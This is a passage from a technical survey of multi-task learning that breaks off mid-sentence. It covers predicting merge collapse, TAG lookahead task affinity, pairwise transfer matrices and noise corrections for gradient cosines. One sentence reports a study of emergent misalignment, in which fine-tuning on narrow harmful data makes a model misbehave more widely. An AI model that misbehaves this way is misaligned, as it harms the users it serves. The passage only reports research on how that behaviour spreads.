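The most direct test covers 22 merges of language models. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, called a merge destructive if it scored more than 10 points below the original pretrained model or became very poor at predicting text. Seven merges were destructive, and the other 15 stayed within a point of the original model or beat it. For each candidate statistic, Lee and colleagues computed the chance that its value is higher for a destructive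 merge than for a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chance was 0.98 or more for statistics based on the size of the changes, 0.08 for a measure of how far the changes fail to line up, and 0.25 for the share of the disagreement due to opposite signs. The last two are below 0.5 because destructive merges tended to show less conflict than harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues didn't score sign agreement itself in this comparison, but in the merge where they checked, it was almost perfectly correlated across layers (0.998) with the complement of the first of these conflict measures. Two cases show how the reversal comes about. A merge of eight models had the highest share of opposite-sign disagreement, 0.72, and scored 68.0 against the original model's 68.1. A coding model merged with its own instruction-tuned version had a share of only 0.013, and its score fell to 39.3. A merge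 counts as a failure here only if its score collapses below the original model's, so the test could miss a smaller loss compared with each specialist, which is closer to negative transfer.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, measured performance against the specialists for 190 pairs of image-classification models and five merging methods, including TIES. They predicted the merged model's accuracy from 28 statistics, none of which counts matching signs. For pairs involving a task left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and model. Removing the statistics that compare task vectors directly, including their cosine, lowered the average correlation by only about 0.01, while removing those based on gradients lowered it by 0.13 to 0.15. The most influential gradient statistic was the distance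 between the two models' gradients, which depends on the gradients' size as well as their direction.

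## Scoring one objective's update by its effect on another's loss

The dot product of two gradients only estimates how a step for objective A will change objective B's loss. Taking the step, recomputing B's loss and then restoring the parameters measures the change directly. The relative fall in B's loss is the lookahead affinity of A onto B. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) introduced TAG (Task Affinity Groupings), a method that uses this affinity to choose which tasks should share a network.

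### The trial update

TAG first trains one network on all the tasks together. At each training step, it does the following for every task i:

1. It computes task i's gradient g_i on the shared parameters θ, using the current batch of data.
2. It makes a trial update, θ′ = θ − ηg_i, leaving the output layers as they were.
3. It recomputes the loss of every task j on the same batch.
4. It records the score Z(i→j) = 1 − L_j(θ′)/L_j(θ).
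5. It restores θ.

The network then takes its ordinary joint step. At the end of the run, TAG averages each pair's scores over all the steps. A score of 0.1 at one step means the update for i cut j's loss by 10%, and a negative score means j's loss rose.

This recomputation requires many passes through the model. Wang, Pan and Yu (2024) calculate in *Towards Principled Task Grouping for Multi-Task Learning* that scoring one step for n tasks takes n² + n forward passes, which compute losses, and n backward passes, which compute gradients. For nine tasks, that is 90 forward passes and 9 backward passes.

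Fifty and colleagues argue that scores from the training batch can reasonably replace scores from held-out validation data when i and j are different tasks. The argument fails for a task's effect on itself, because a step that fits a batch lowers the loss on that batch more than on new data. TAG therefore never puts a task in a group by itself when it runs on training data.

In the two-parameter example with η = 0.1, A's affinity onto B at (0, 4) is 1 − 7.085/8.5 ≈ 0.17. The score falls as joint training moves down the y axis:

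| Position | B's loss before the trial step | B's loss after it | Affinity of A onto B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 8.5 | 7.085 | 0.17 |
| (0, 2) | 2.5 | 2.225 | 0.11 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| (0, ½) | 0.625 | 0.706 | −0.13 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.605 | −0.21 |

The average over training depends on how long the run lasts. With the same learning rate for the joint steps, A's affinity onto B averages 0.04 over the first 10 steps, −0.07 over the first 20 and −0.18 over the first 100. The 10-step average would make A and B look like good partners, although joint training ends up harming both. Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization*, object to the averaging because affinities change a great deal during training. They also object that the trial update ignores the output layers, which change along with the shared parameters in real training.

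### What the score measures

Expanding L_j to second order shows how the score relates to the gradients:

L_j(θ − ηg_i) ≈ L_j(θ) − η g_i·g_j + ½η² g_iᵀH_jg_i

Here H_j is the Hessian of L_j, a table of second derivatives, and g_iᵀH_jg_i is the curvature of L_j along i's step multiplied by the squared length of g_i. Substituting this into the score gives

Z(i→j) ≈ (η g_i·g_j − ½η² g_iᵀH_jg_i) / L_j(θ)

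Lookahead affinity is therefore the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients, divided by the target's loss, minus a curvature term. This formula is exact in the example because both losses are quadratic. The score in each row of the table is 0.2 times the gradient cosine, minus 0.01 for curvature, so it is −0.01 at (0, 1), where the gradients are at right angles.

For short steps the curvature term is negligible, so the trial update adds little to what the gradients already show. In *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024) measured how the error of a first-order approximation grows as the weights move further. They trained models on all tasks, then fine-tuned them on random subsets. For the language model BERT, the squared error rose from 0.0000036 when fine-tuning had moved the weights by 1% to 0.0051 when it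 had moved them by 10%. For a graph network it rose from 0.00042 to 0.034. These distances come from whole fine-tuning runs, and a single training step usually moves the weights much less.

Unlike the cosine, lookahead affinity can differ in the two directions. At (½, 0), where joint training settles with weight 1 on A and ⅓ on B, A's affinity onto B is −0.07, while B's affinity onto A is −0.69. The dot product is −0.75 in both directions. Most of the difference comes from dividing by the losses, since B's loss is nine times A's. The rest arises because B's gradient is three times as long as A's, which makes its curvature term larger.

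Dividing by the loss lets one compare tasks whose losses are in different units. Multiplying L_B by 100 doesn't change A's affinity onto B, though it makes B's own trial step 100 times as long. However, adding 1 to L_B would change A's affinity onto B at (0, 0) from −0.21 to −0.07, even though the gradient, and therefore training, would be the same. Many real losses can't reach zero because some labels are noisy or unpredictable, and this floor shrinks the scores in the same way. The floor doesn't affect which partner scores highest for a given task at a given step, but it does affect comparisons between target tasks and each step's weight in the average.

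### From scores to groups

To group tasks using these scores, the user first chooses how many networks to train. TAG scores a group's effect on a task by averaging the other members' affinities onto it, so two partners with affinities of 0.2 and −0.1 give a score of 0.05. It then searches for the set of groups with the highest total score, counting each task only in the group where it scores highest. A task can also join a second group solely to help the other tasks in it.

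Averaging is a strong assumption because, to first order, the effects of several gradients add up when a joint step uses their sum. Four partners that each lower a loss by 1% would together lower it by about 4%, but TAG's group score would still be 0.01, the same as for one such partner. TAG's branch-and-bound search can also be slow. When Wang, Pan and Yu tried this kind of search on nine tasks with their own affinity score, it didn't finish within eight hours for four groups, whereas their integer-programming method took four seconds.

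Fifty and colleagues tested TAG on two image datasets. On Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes, they used five tasks, including estimating depth and finding edges. On CelebA, the celebrity photographs that Chen and colleagues also used, they chose nine of the 40 attributes. The table gives the total test loss for Taskonomy and the sum of the nine error rates, in percent, for CelebA. "Cosine" refers to the same kind of grouping, but with gradient cosines as the scores, and "best possible" comes from an exhaustive search.

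| Method | Taskonomy, 2 groups | Taskonomy, 3 groups | CelebA, 2 groups | CelebA, 3 groups | CelebA, 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | 0.529 | 0.525 | 49.66 | 49.52 | 49.49 |
| Cosine | 0.529 | 0.525 | 49.86 | 50.63 | 49.51 |
| Best possible | 0.518 | 0.486 | 49.37 | 48.92 | 48.57 |

One network trained on all the tasks scored 0.594 on Taskonomy and 50.00 on CelebA. Separate networks for each task scored 0.535 and 49.99.

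TAG's headline result was a 10.0% lower Taskonomy test loss than training all five tasks together, averaged over the two group sizes. The totals above give 11.3%. But five separate networks already had a loss 10.0% lower than the joint network, and TAG's groups improved on them by only about 1.5%, so their main advantage was needing two or three networks instead of five. Extra capacity doesn't explain the gap between TAG and joint training, because tripling the width of the joint network only lowered its loss to 0.587.

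Lookahead affinity and the cosine led to the same groups on Taskonomy, so those results give no reason to prefer lookahead affinity. Each Taskonomy figure also comes from a single training run. On CelebA, where Fifty and colleagues averaged three runs, TAG did better than the cosine for every number of groups tested, but the margin was tiny with four groups. With three groups, the margin was 1.11 points, of which 0.77 came from one attribute.

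TAG was 11.6 times faster than a leading grouping method of the time, but its groups were still noticeably worse than the best possible ones, especially with three groups on Taskonomy. Choosing groups from the results of fully training pairs of tasks gave a loss of 0.492 in that setting. With two groups, the same approach had a loss of 0.540, which was worse than TAG's. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) found no TAG grouping that reliably beat joint training on a drug-target dataset.

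Fifty and colleagues also found that scoring every tenth step worked as well as scoring every step, which removes much of the computation. In two CelebA examples, the affinity between a pair of attributes stayed about the same when the other tasks in the network changed, though they warn that this may not hold if an added task badly disrupts training. The best groupings changed with the learning rate and batch size, so a grouping reflects how the network trains as well as how the tasks relate. New training settings may therefore require new scores.

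### The reported correlation of 0.93

The strongest-looking evidence for TAG is a correlation of 0.93 on CelebA. For each of the nine attributes, Fifty and colleagues compared its performance with the partner that had the highest affinity onto it and its performance with the partner that turned out to be best. The 0.93 is the correlation between these two results across the nine attributes, but it is easy to misread as the correlation between affinity and transfer gain.

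A poor method for choosing partners could still do well on this test. If some attributes benefit from almost any partner and others from none, the chosen and best partners will give similar results whether or not the affinities are informative. The correlation also depends heavily on one attribute, a9. Without a9, it falls to about 0.63. With only eight attributes left, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten.

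TAG failed to find a helpful partner for one attribute, a8. The other tasks' affinities onto a8 were nearly all the same, with a range of only 0.04. For the other attributes, the range was between 0.16 and 0.47. Fifty and colleagues suggest that TAG struggles when no other task has much effect on the target's loss.

### When higher affinity means a better joint step

A trial update for one task is not the step that joint training takes, because the target's own gradient moves the parameters as well. Fifty and colleagues therefore asked when the partner with the higher affinity also gives the better joint step. They considered a target task a and two possible partners, b and c, where b has the higher affinity onto a. They assumed that the curvature of a's loss always lies between two positive numbers, α and β, which makes the loss convex. They also assumed that the learning rate is at most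 1/β and that all three gradients have the same length. Under these assumptions, they state that a joint step for a and b lowers a's loss more than a joint step for a and c, provided that

cos(g_a, g_c) ≤ −1 + (η/4) · αβ/(β − α)

This condition is very restrictive. If β is ten times α, the right-hand side is at most −0.97, so c must pull almost directly against a.

Fifty and colleagues give a counterexample in which their condition fails and the task with the higher affinity is the worse training partner. Task a's loss is ½(x² + 10y²), which equals 7 at the starting point (−2, −1). The gradients of tasks b and c have length 1, and the learning rate η is 0.09. A step for b alone lowers a's loss to 6.96 and a step for c alone lowers it to 6.98, so b has the higher affinity. But a joint step for a and c leaves a's loss about 0.02 lower than a joint step for a and b. Curvature causes the reversal,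 and with a learning rate below about 0.042, b would be the better partner in both comparisons. In a second example, Fifty and colleagues replace c with a task whose gradient meets the condition, and b then gives the better joint step as well.

But the stated condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the loss and learning rate are the same but training starts at (1, 0.1), where g_a = (1, 1) and the loss is 0.55. Let g_b = (−1, −1) and g_c = (−0.8, −1.166), which has the same length and a cosine of −0.98 with g_a, so the condition holds. A step for b alone raises a's loss to 0.775 and a step for c alone raises it to 0.785, so b has the higher affinity. But g_a and g_b cancel, so a joint step for a and b leaves the loss at 0.55, while a joint step for a and c lowers it to 0.548. The published proof drops a term when rearranging an inequality. With the term restored, the condition can hold only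 when the cosine is exactly −1.

Jeong and Yoon prove a version that doesn't need convexity. If the learning rate η is small enough, the gradient of the partner with the higher affinity has the larger dot product with the target's gradient, and a joint step with that partner leaves the target's loss lower than a joint step with the other partner would. This holds because the curvature terms in the expansion above vanish faster than the rest as η shrinks. The threshold for η depends on the losses and gradients, and is about 0.042 in the counterexample.

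Wang, Pan and Yu avoid the problem by changing what they measure. They compare task j's loss after a joint step for i and j with its loss after a step for j alone:

S(i→j) = 1 − L_j(after a joint step) / L_j(after a step for j alone)

The partner with the higher score then gives the better joint step by definition. In the two-parameter example at (0, 0), the joint step doesn't change the parameters and leaves B's loss at 0.5, while a step for B alone would lower it to 0.405, so the score is −0.23. This score is closer to transfer gain because it compares joint training with training on one task, but it covers only a single step. It also needs 171 forward passes for nine tasks, while TAG needs 90.

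### Replacing the trial update with dot products

A 2026 method, ETAP, goes the other way and leaves out the trial update altogether. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, compute the first-order part of lookahead affinity from gradients that joint training produces anyway. They also allow for momentum, a common technique in which each update includes a fraction of the previous one. Their score at each step is

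z(i→j) = g_j·(ηg_i − μv) / L_j

where v is the previous update and μ is the fraction of it that carries over. As in TAG, they average the scores over training. Without momentum, the formula is TAG's score minus the curvature term, and in the two-parameter example it gives 0.18 at (0, 4) and −0.20 at (0, 0).

With momentum, the score includes movement that task i didn't cause. Suppose joint training starts at (0, 4) with η = 0.1 and μ = 0.9. The first step leads to (0, 3.2), where A's score onto B is 0.57 with the momentum term and 0.16 without it. The difference comes from the previous joint update, to which A's and B's gradients contributed equally. In the formula, v has no task label, so the momentum term appears to be the same for every partner of B. It can't change which partner ranks highest, but it can make a harmful partner's score positive.

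Ayman and colleagues report that their scores took 2.51 hours to compute on CelebA, compared with 6.88 hours for TAG, although elsewhere they put the saving on that dataset at only 46%. Their method, ETAP, predicts transfer gain by fitting a curve from the averaged scores to the measured gains of a few groups, then correcting the remaining errors according to which tasks a group contains. On four datasets, the uncorrected scores had correlations of 0.32 to 0.47 with the measured gains of task pairs, somewhat higher than TAG's.

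*ChemOPD* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the first-order version to group 20 chemistry tasks for training specialised copies of Qwen3-8B, a large language model with about 8 billion parameters. It measures the gradients only once, before the specialised training begins, and takes the source's and target's gradients from separate samples of data. Sharing a batch, as TAG does, can make two gradients look more alike than they are. The paper defines a score that divides the dot product by the target's loss, but it forms the groups with the cosine so that tasks with large gradients don't dominate. Ten fresh draws of the samples all produced the same groups.

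## Transfer matrices from training tasks in pairs

A transfer matrix records the final results that gradient cosines, sign counts and lookahead affinities are meant to predict. Each row is a training task, each column is a test task, and each entry is how much training on the row task changes final performance on the column task. The entries depend on how researchers combined the two tasks and which model they used for comparison, and both vary across published matrices.

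### Training in sequence or together

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) built a matrix for 26 visual tasks from about 4 million indoor images, each labelled for every task. They trained a separate network for each task. Then, for each pair of source and target tasks, they froze the source network's encoder, the layers that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a small new network to predict the target task's output from those features. The small network had 8 to 120 times less training data than the original networks, so it could do well only if the features already held the right information in an accessible form.

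The losses of the 26 tasks are on different scales, so Zamir and colleagues ranked the sources for each target instead of comparing losses. They counted how often one source beat another on individual test images and converted the counts into scores that sum to 1. These scores compare sources only with each other, so they can't be used to detect negative transfer, even when every source harms the target.

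In this procedure, the source task finishes training before the target task starts, and the encoder then stays fixed. Unlike in joint training, the two tasks' gradients never act on the same parameters at the same time. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) tested whether sequential transfer predicts the results of joint training. They used five tasks from the same image set: labelling objects (semantic segmentation), estimating depth, estimating surface normals (the direction each surface faces), finding keypoints and finding edges. They trained a joint network for each of the ten pairs and averaged the two tasks' effects on each other.

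The correlation with the Taskonomy scores was −0.12. Depth and normals had the highest transfer score of any pair, but on average they did slightly worse when trained together than separately. Normals and edges were the best pair in joint training but had the second-lowest transfer score. The correlation was −0.14 with a larger network, −0.24 with less data and −0.15 with other tasks. With only ten pairs, a correlation of −0.12 is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.55. Sequential transfer is therefore an unreliable guide to joint training, but these results don't rule out a modest relationship.

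Language models show a similar gap. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using the same source task to help a target task. Mixing source examples into every batch improved performance on the target. Starting from an adapter (a small set of added weights) already trained on the source gave none of that gain, because further training erased its early advantage. Adding a penalty that kept pulling the weights towards the source adapter gave about two thirds of the gain.

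Sequential training can also harm performance in cases where joint training does not. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning and found that training on science and logic one after the other, in either order, lowered the logic score, while mixing them improved both scores. With mathematics added, training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave a logic score of 63.8, compared with 95.4 for mixed training.

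### Part of a measured matrix

The matrix for Standley and colleagues' smaller network, which has about 4 million parameters, shows that joint training can affect the two tasks in a pair very differently. Each entry is the percentage improvement in the column task from training with the row task, compared with training alone on a network half the size.

| Trained with | Segmentation | Depth | Normals | Keypoints | Edges |
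|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | – | −5.4 | −11.3 | −4.3 | −34.6 |
| Depth | 4.2 | – | −3.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Normals | 8.5 | 2.5 | – | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| Keypoints | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 | – | −5.3 |
| Edges | 3.1 | −0.9 | −4.4 | 1.4 | – |

Segmentation improved with every partner task, but each partner got worse when trained with it. Training with normals improved all four partner tasks, but normals did not improve with any of them. Averaging the two directions hides these differences. For example, the average for segmentation and edges is −15.8%, although segmentation improved.

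Standley and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a network of 16.5 million parameters, and again with that network and only 5% of the images. Several entries changed sign:

| Effect | Small network | Large network | Large network, 5% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation on edges | −34.6 | 27.8 | −21.9 |
| Depth on segmentation | 4.2 | 1.7 | −12.6 |
| Depth on normals | −3.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
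| Normals on keypoints | 1.4 | 89.0 | −1.4 |
| Normals on depth | 2.5 | 7.1 | 15.4 |

Across all 20 entries, the correlation between the small and large networks' results was only 0.08. For the large network, the correlation between results with all the data and results with 5% of it was 0.56. Most entries in the low-data matrix were negative, although joint training might be expected to help most when data are scarce.

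Some of this instability may come from the single-task networks. Every entry in a column uses the same single-task network as its baseline, so if that network trained badly, the whole column would look too good. In the large network's matrix, all four partners appeared to improve edge detection by at least 25%, which is what a poor baseline would produce. Standley and colleagues didn't search for the best training settings, so this effect is hard to separate from real changes in the tasks' relationships.

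### How the baseline changes the verdict

Two half-size networks take about as much computation to run as one joint network. That makes them the right comparison for someone with a fixed computing budget, but not for someone asking whether the second task harmed the first. The transfer gain defined earlier compares networks of the same size. Standley and colleagues report both comparisons for the small network, averaged over all groups of each size:

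| Tasks in the joint network | Compared with full-size single-task networks | Compared with single-task networks of the same total size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
| 3 | −7.23% | 4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | 4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | 0.34% |

Both columns use the same joint networks, but for three or more tasks the result changes from harm in one column to benefit in the other. Many of the small positive entries in the pairwise matrix would probably be negative with full-size baselines.

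Standley and colleagues gave every task's loss the same weight, so each entry describes the effect only at equal weights. Tuning the weights separately for each target would shrink the negative entries. But in the two-parameter example, lowering B's weight to ⅓ helps A and raises B's loss to 1⅛. A matrix with separately tuned weights for each entry could therefore contain good results for A and B that no single network achieves together.

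Percentage gains can mislead, because the single-task loss minus the joint loss can be divided by either loss. If the single-task loss is 0.4 and the joint loss is 0.5, the gain is −25% of the single-task loss or −20% of the joint loss. In the two-parameter example with equal weights, the single-task loss is 0 and the joint loss is ½, so the gain is −100% of the joint loss and undefined as a percentage of the single-task loss. With B's weight at ⅓, the gain is still −100% of the joint loss for both objectives, although B's loss is now nine times A's. When the single-task loss can be close to zero, the plain difference is more informative.

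### The number of training runs

A full pairwise matrix for n tasks requires training n single-task baselines and n(n − 1)/2 joint models, each of which fills two entries. Testing every group requires 2ⁿ − 1 models, including the single-task ones. Five tasks form 10 pairs and 31 groups, and 20 tasks form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. With 100 tasks, there are 4,950 pairs and far too many groups to train them all.

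Standley and colleagues estimate a task's loss in a larger group by averaging its losses in pairs. If task a has a loss of 0.1 when trained with b and 0.6 when trained with c, its estimated loss in the group of three is 0.35. Groupings based on these estimates always performed close to the best possible ones. However, with five tasks, the method trained 20 of the 36 candidate networks and saved about 45% of the training time. Stopping every network early saved about 95% but generally led to worse groupings.

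Like TAG's averages, these estimates can't represent effects that build up as objectives are added. Suppose the two-parameter example gains a third objective, C, with the same loss as A. B's loss is ½ when trained with A and ½ when trained with C, so its estimated loss when trained with both is also ½. But equal-weight joint training on all three settles at x = ⅓, where B's loss is 8/9.

Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, sample groups directly. For one target task and k possible sources, their method works as follows:

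1. It draws random groups of sources, all of the same size, and trains a joint model on each group plus the target.
2. It records the target's loss for each group.
3. It fits a linear regression that gives each source a score, so that the scores in a group add up to approximately the target's loss.
4. It predicts the loss for a new group by adding up its members' scores, and compares the prediction with the single-task loss.

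Because all the groups are the same size, each score includes a share of the target's ordinary loss. Comparing scores can show that one source is better than another, but a single score doesn't show whether its source helps.

Li, Nguyen and Zhang found that at most eight training runs per source task were enough to fit the regression. In one test, each task was to predict from census data whether a person in one of 51 regions earned more than $50,000. Using 400 groups of five sources, they predicted whether a new group would help or harm the target, with an average F1 score of 0.82 over four target regions. F1 is 1 when a method finds every case of the rarer outcome without false alarms. Across 16 target tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.8. The method takes fewer runs than training every group but more than training every pair. For one target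 with 50 sources, it took 400 runs, whereas training the target with each source separately would take 50.

Grad-TAG, by Li, Sharma and Zhang, avoids most of these runs by using the first-order approximation described earlier. They wanted to estimate joint performance directly, partly because an earlier benchmark had found that gradient similarity predicted it inconsistently. Grad-TAG first trains one base model on all the tasks. If further training moves the weights only a little, the model's output on an example is roughly the base model's output plus the dot product of that output's gradient and the change in weights. The gradients are known, so logistic regression can find the weight change that best fits the labels for a group of tasks. A random projection shortens each gradient, in one experiment from 683,370 numbers to 200, which makes the regression fast. Grad-TAG then applies the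 estimated change to the base model and tests the result. It repeats this for every group and averages the estimates over several base models.

Li, Sharma and Zhang tested the estimates on a social-network dataset with 100 tasks. They report that estimates of affinities averaged over many groups of ten tasks were within 2.7% of the true values, at 3% of the computation. For pairs, the error was 5.7%, at about 2% of the computation.

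Both percentages are ratios of squared quantities, so they understate the typical error. Their square roots put it at about 16% of a typical score for groups and 24% for pairs. The scores are the raw results of joint training, not gains over a baseline. If they were around 0.8, a 16% error would be about 0.13, while Grad-TAG's final groups beat single-task training by only 2.1%. The groups were still about as good as those from methods that need much more compute, so the estimates may rank partners well even if they are too imprecise to show whether training a particular pair together helps or hurts.

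### Matrices for language models

A language model can attempt a task it has not trained on, so many recent matrices come from fine-tuning on task A alone and testing on task B. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), for example, measures how much fine-tuning on A changes the model's score on B. These experiments don't use B's gradient, and a negative entry may reflect forgetting that some training on B would prevent. *Vero* (2026) trained vision-language models by reinforcement learning on one category of task at a time. One of the models lost 15.8 to 35.5 points on captioning and instruction following when trained on any other category. Training on a mixture of all the categories prevented this loss.

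*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses this design to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely. In its 12 × 12 matrices, the misbehaviour spread readily to new subject areas when the task type stayed the same, but much less to other task types. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned models on four materials-science tasks and found less structure, with most effects on other tasks within the noise.

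Meng and colleagues' matrix is closer to a test of joint training. They mixed each source half and half with 50 target examples and compared the result with training on those 50 examples alone, averaging five runs. Adding a German news task raised the loss on science questions by 0.27, whereas adding science questions lowered the loss on the German task by 0.75. The benefit also depended on the amount of target data. On one arithmetic task, well-chosen source data raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points with ten target examples, but the gain shrank as the number of target examples grew. On other classification tasks, adding source data eventually lowered accuracy.

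For pretraining, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) expresses transfer between 38 languages as a saving in training text. The score is (2d − t)/d, where d is the amount of text a single-language model needs to reach a given loss and t is the amount a half-and-half bilingual model needs. The score is zero when both models have seen the same amount of the target language. A comparison at equal total text would be less favorable to the bilingual model, since half of its text is in the other language. The scores for the two directions of a language pair had a correlation of −0.11, although related languages with the same script tended to help each other about equally. *ATLAS* measured only 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest, so the overall correlation partly reflects the estimation method.

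Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, kept the subject matter roughly constant by generating eight types of question from the same collection of neuroscience papers. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of 6,000 examples, always leaving out the target type, and used a regression like Li, Nguyen and Zhang's to estimate each source's effect. In a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average source with definition questions raised accuracy by 5.3 points on questions that combine several facts. Replacing an average source with those questions lowered accuracy on definition questions by 1.2 points. The effects in the two directions differed by more than the statistical uncertainty in 14 of 28 pairs, and in three of those pairs they clearly had opposite signs.

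A negative entry here means that a source is worse than the average source, which is not necessarily negative transfer. The estimates were still useful for choosing training data. In eight test cases, Siboni and Rostami predicted how much accuracy would change if they switched from an equal mixture of all the sources to the mixture their estimates favoured. They recorded these predictions before the test runs, and the average error was 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change. Dropping the most harmful source and two others raised accuracy on the multi-fact questions from 22% to 34%. These scores come from an automatic comparison with AI-written answers, so they may partly reflect an answer's style.

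Their matrix was also far more stable across model sizes than Standley and colleagues'. The matrices for four smaller models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, correlated with the largest model's matrix at 0.76 to 0.92. Starting from pretrained models and estimating each entry from many runs may both have improved stability. For a second set of papers, which also supplied much less training data, the correlation was at most 0.55.

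Larger models may show less interference. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found groups of at most four tasks with consistent mutual effects in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but nine tasks that all helped each other in a model with 32 billion. In reinforcement learning, *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that a model with 4 billion parameters did worse after joint training on four domains than after training on each separately, with clear gaps in mathematics, chat and following instructions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found no strong sign of interference in a model with 32 billion parameters, where mixed training generally matched or beat single-domain training. The two reinforcement learning experiments used different domains and data, so model size is only one possible explanation for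 the difference.

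## How noise, data and timing change a gradient measurement

Measuring gradients takes less compute than building a transfer matrix, which is the main reason to do it, but the gradients are also only estimates. Researchers usually compute each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data, and a different sample would give a different gradient. The cosine similarity between gradients also depends on which layers researchers include, how the optimizer turns gradients into steps, and how far training has progressed.

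### Why noise pulls the cosine towards zero

Let g_A be objective A's gradient over all the data. A minibatch gives g_A + e_A, where the error e_A, the minibatch noise, averages to zero over many batches. Write n_A for the average of ‖e_A‖² divided by ‖g_A‖². If A and B use independent batches, their errors are unrelated, and every term containing an error drops out of the average dot product:

average of (g_A + e_A)·(g_B + e_B) = g_A·g_B

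The norms behave differently, because the product of an error with itself is never negative:

average of ‖g_A + e_A‖² = (1 + n_A)‖g_A‖²

The measured cosine is therefore roughly

cos(g_A, g_B) / √((1 + n_A)(1 + n_B))

Suppose the true cosine is −1 and n is 99 for both objectives. The denominator is 100, so two exactly opposed gradients appear to have a cosine of −0.01. The measurement can still be very repeatable. If the noise were spread evenly over a million parameters, single measurements would vary by only about 0.001 around −0.01.

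*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) shows that noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so n equals a "noise scale" divided by the number of examples in the batch. The noise scale is the noise variance of a single example's gradient divided by ‖g‖². Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured the noise scale for small networks learning to control simulated bodies, where each example is one attempt at the task. It ranged from 13 for a short pendulum task to 4,032 for long runs with a simulated runner. At a noise scale of 4,032, two identical objectives would have a measured cosine of about 0.016 with independent batches of 64 attempts, and 0.20 with independent batches of 1,024.

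Noise can also be large in ordinary supervised training. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) found it considerably larger than the gradient for a network learning to read handwritten digits with batches of 256. But *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found noise scales several orders of magnitude below 4,096 documents for the OLMo language models, so a gradient from a batch that large would need little correction.

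Wei and colleagues also tested the formula. They compared minibatch gradients with a reference gradient from about two million attempts, so only the minibatch gradient was noisy and the denominator was √(1 + n). Predictions for smaller batches, based on measurements at 65,536 attempts, had a median error of 0.003 for the runner and 0.015 for the pendulum. They were least accurate for the smallest pendulum batches, with a median error of 0.047 at 16 attempts. The approximation works well when the squared norm varies little between batches.

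A cosine near zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing n. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports a cosine of −0.0002 ± 0.028 between the gradients for resistivity and hardness, and concludes that they are essentially orthogonal, with a hint of conflict. But the average is 140 times smaller than the spread, and it could be near zero because the objectives are unrelated or because the gradients are very noisy. The same ambiguity applies to the nearly orthogonal gradients that *PiKE* (2025) describes in large language models.

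### Correcting the norms

The remedy is to estimate each squared norm from two independent half-batches. Let a₁ and a₂ be A's gradients on the two halves. Their errors are unrelated, so a₁·a₂ averages to ‖g_A‖² with no inflation. Doing the same for B gives a corrected cosine:

average of (measured g_A · measured g_B) / √(average of a₁·a₂ × average of b₁·b₂)

In the example with n = 99, the raw squared norms are 100 times too large on average. The half-batch products average to the right value, and the corrected cosine is −1.

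The averages should cover many batches with the parameters held fixed, and the division should come after the averaging. With n = 99 and noise spread evenly over 10,000 parameters, the typical error in a single value of a₁·a₂ is about twice the quantity it estimates. The value is often negative, so it has no real square root. Averaging a thousand uncorrected cosines doesn't correct them, because noise shrinks them all by the same factor.

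The corrected cosine is a ratio of estimates, so it keeps a small bias and needs its own error bar. Wei and colleagues computed an error bar for a similar quantity by leaving out each of eight groups of batches in turn. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) finds that, for a given number of examples, smaller batches estimate the noise scale with a lower standard error. One can therefore reduce the error by cutting a batch into many pieces and averaging the dot products of all distinct pairs.

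A simple check is to compute the cosine between gradients from two independent batches of the same objective. It would be 1 without noise, and with noise it is about 1/(1 + n). In Wei and colleagues' reference data, gradients from independent halves had a cosine of at least 0.986, which implies that the full reference gradient had a cosine of at least 0.996 with the true gradient. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a similar check for 100 vision-language datasets, where gradients from 200 examples and from 1,000 had an average cosine of 0.847. If the 200 were among the 1,000, gradients from two fresh samples of 200 from one dataset would have a cosine of only about 0.65.

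This comparison also guards against mistaking variation within a task for conflict between tasks. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* found that gradient directions can conflict more between samples of one task than between different tasks.

### Gradients from the same batch

When two tasks use the same inputs, it is cheaper to compute both gradients from one batch. Their errors are then correlated, because an unusual image affects both. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the measured cosine is roughly

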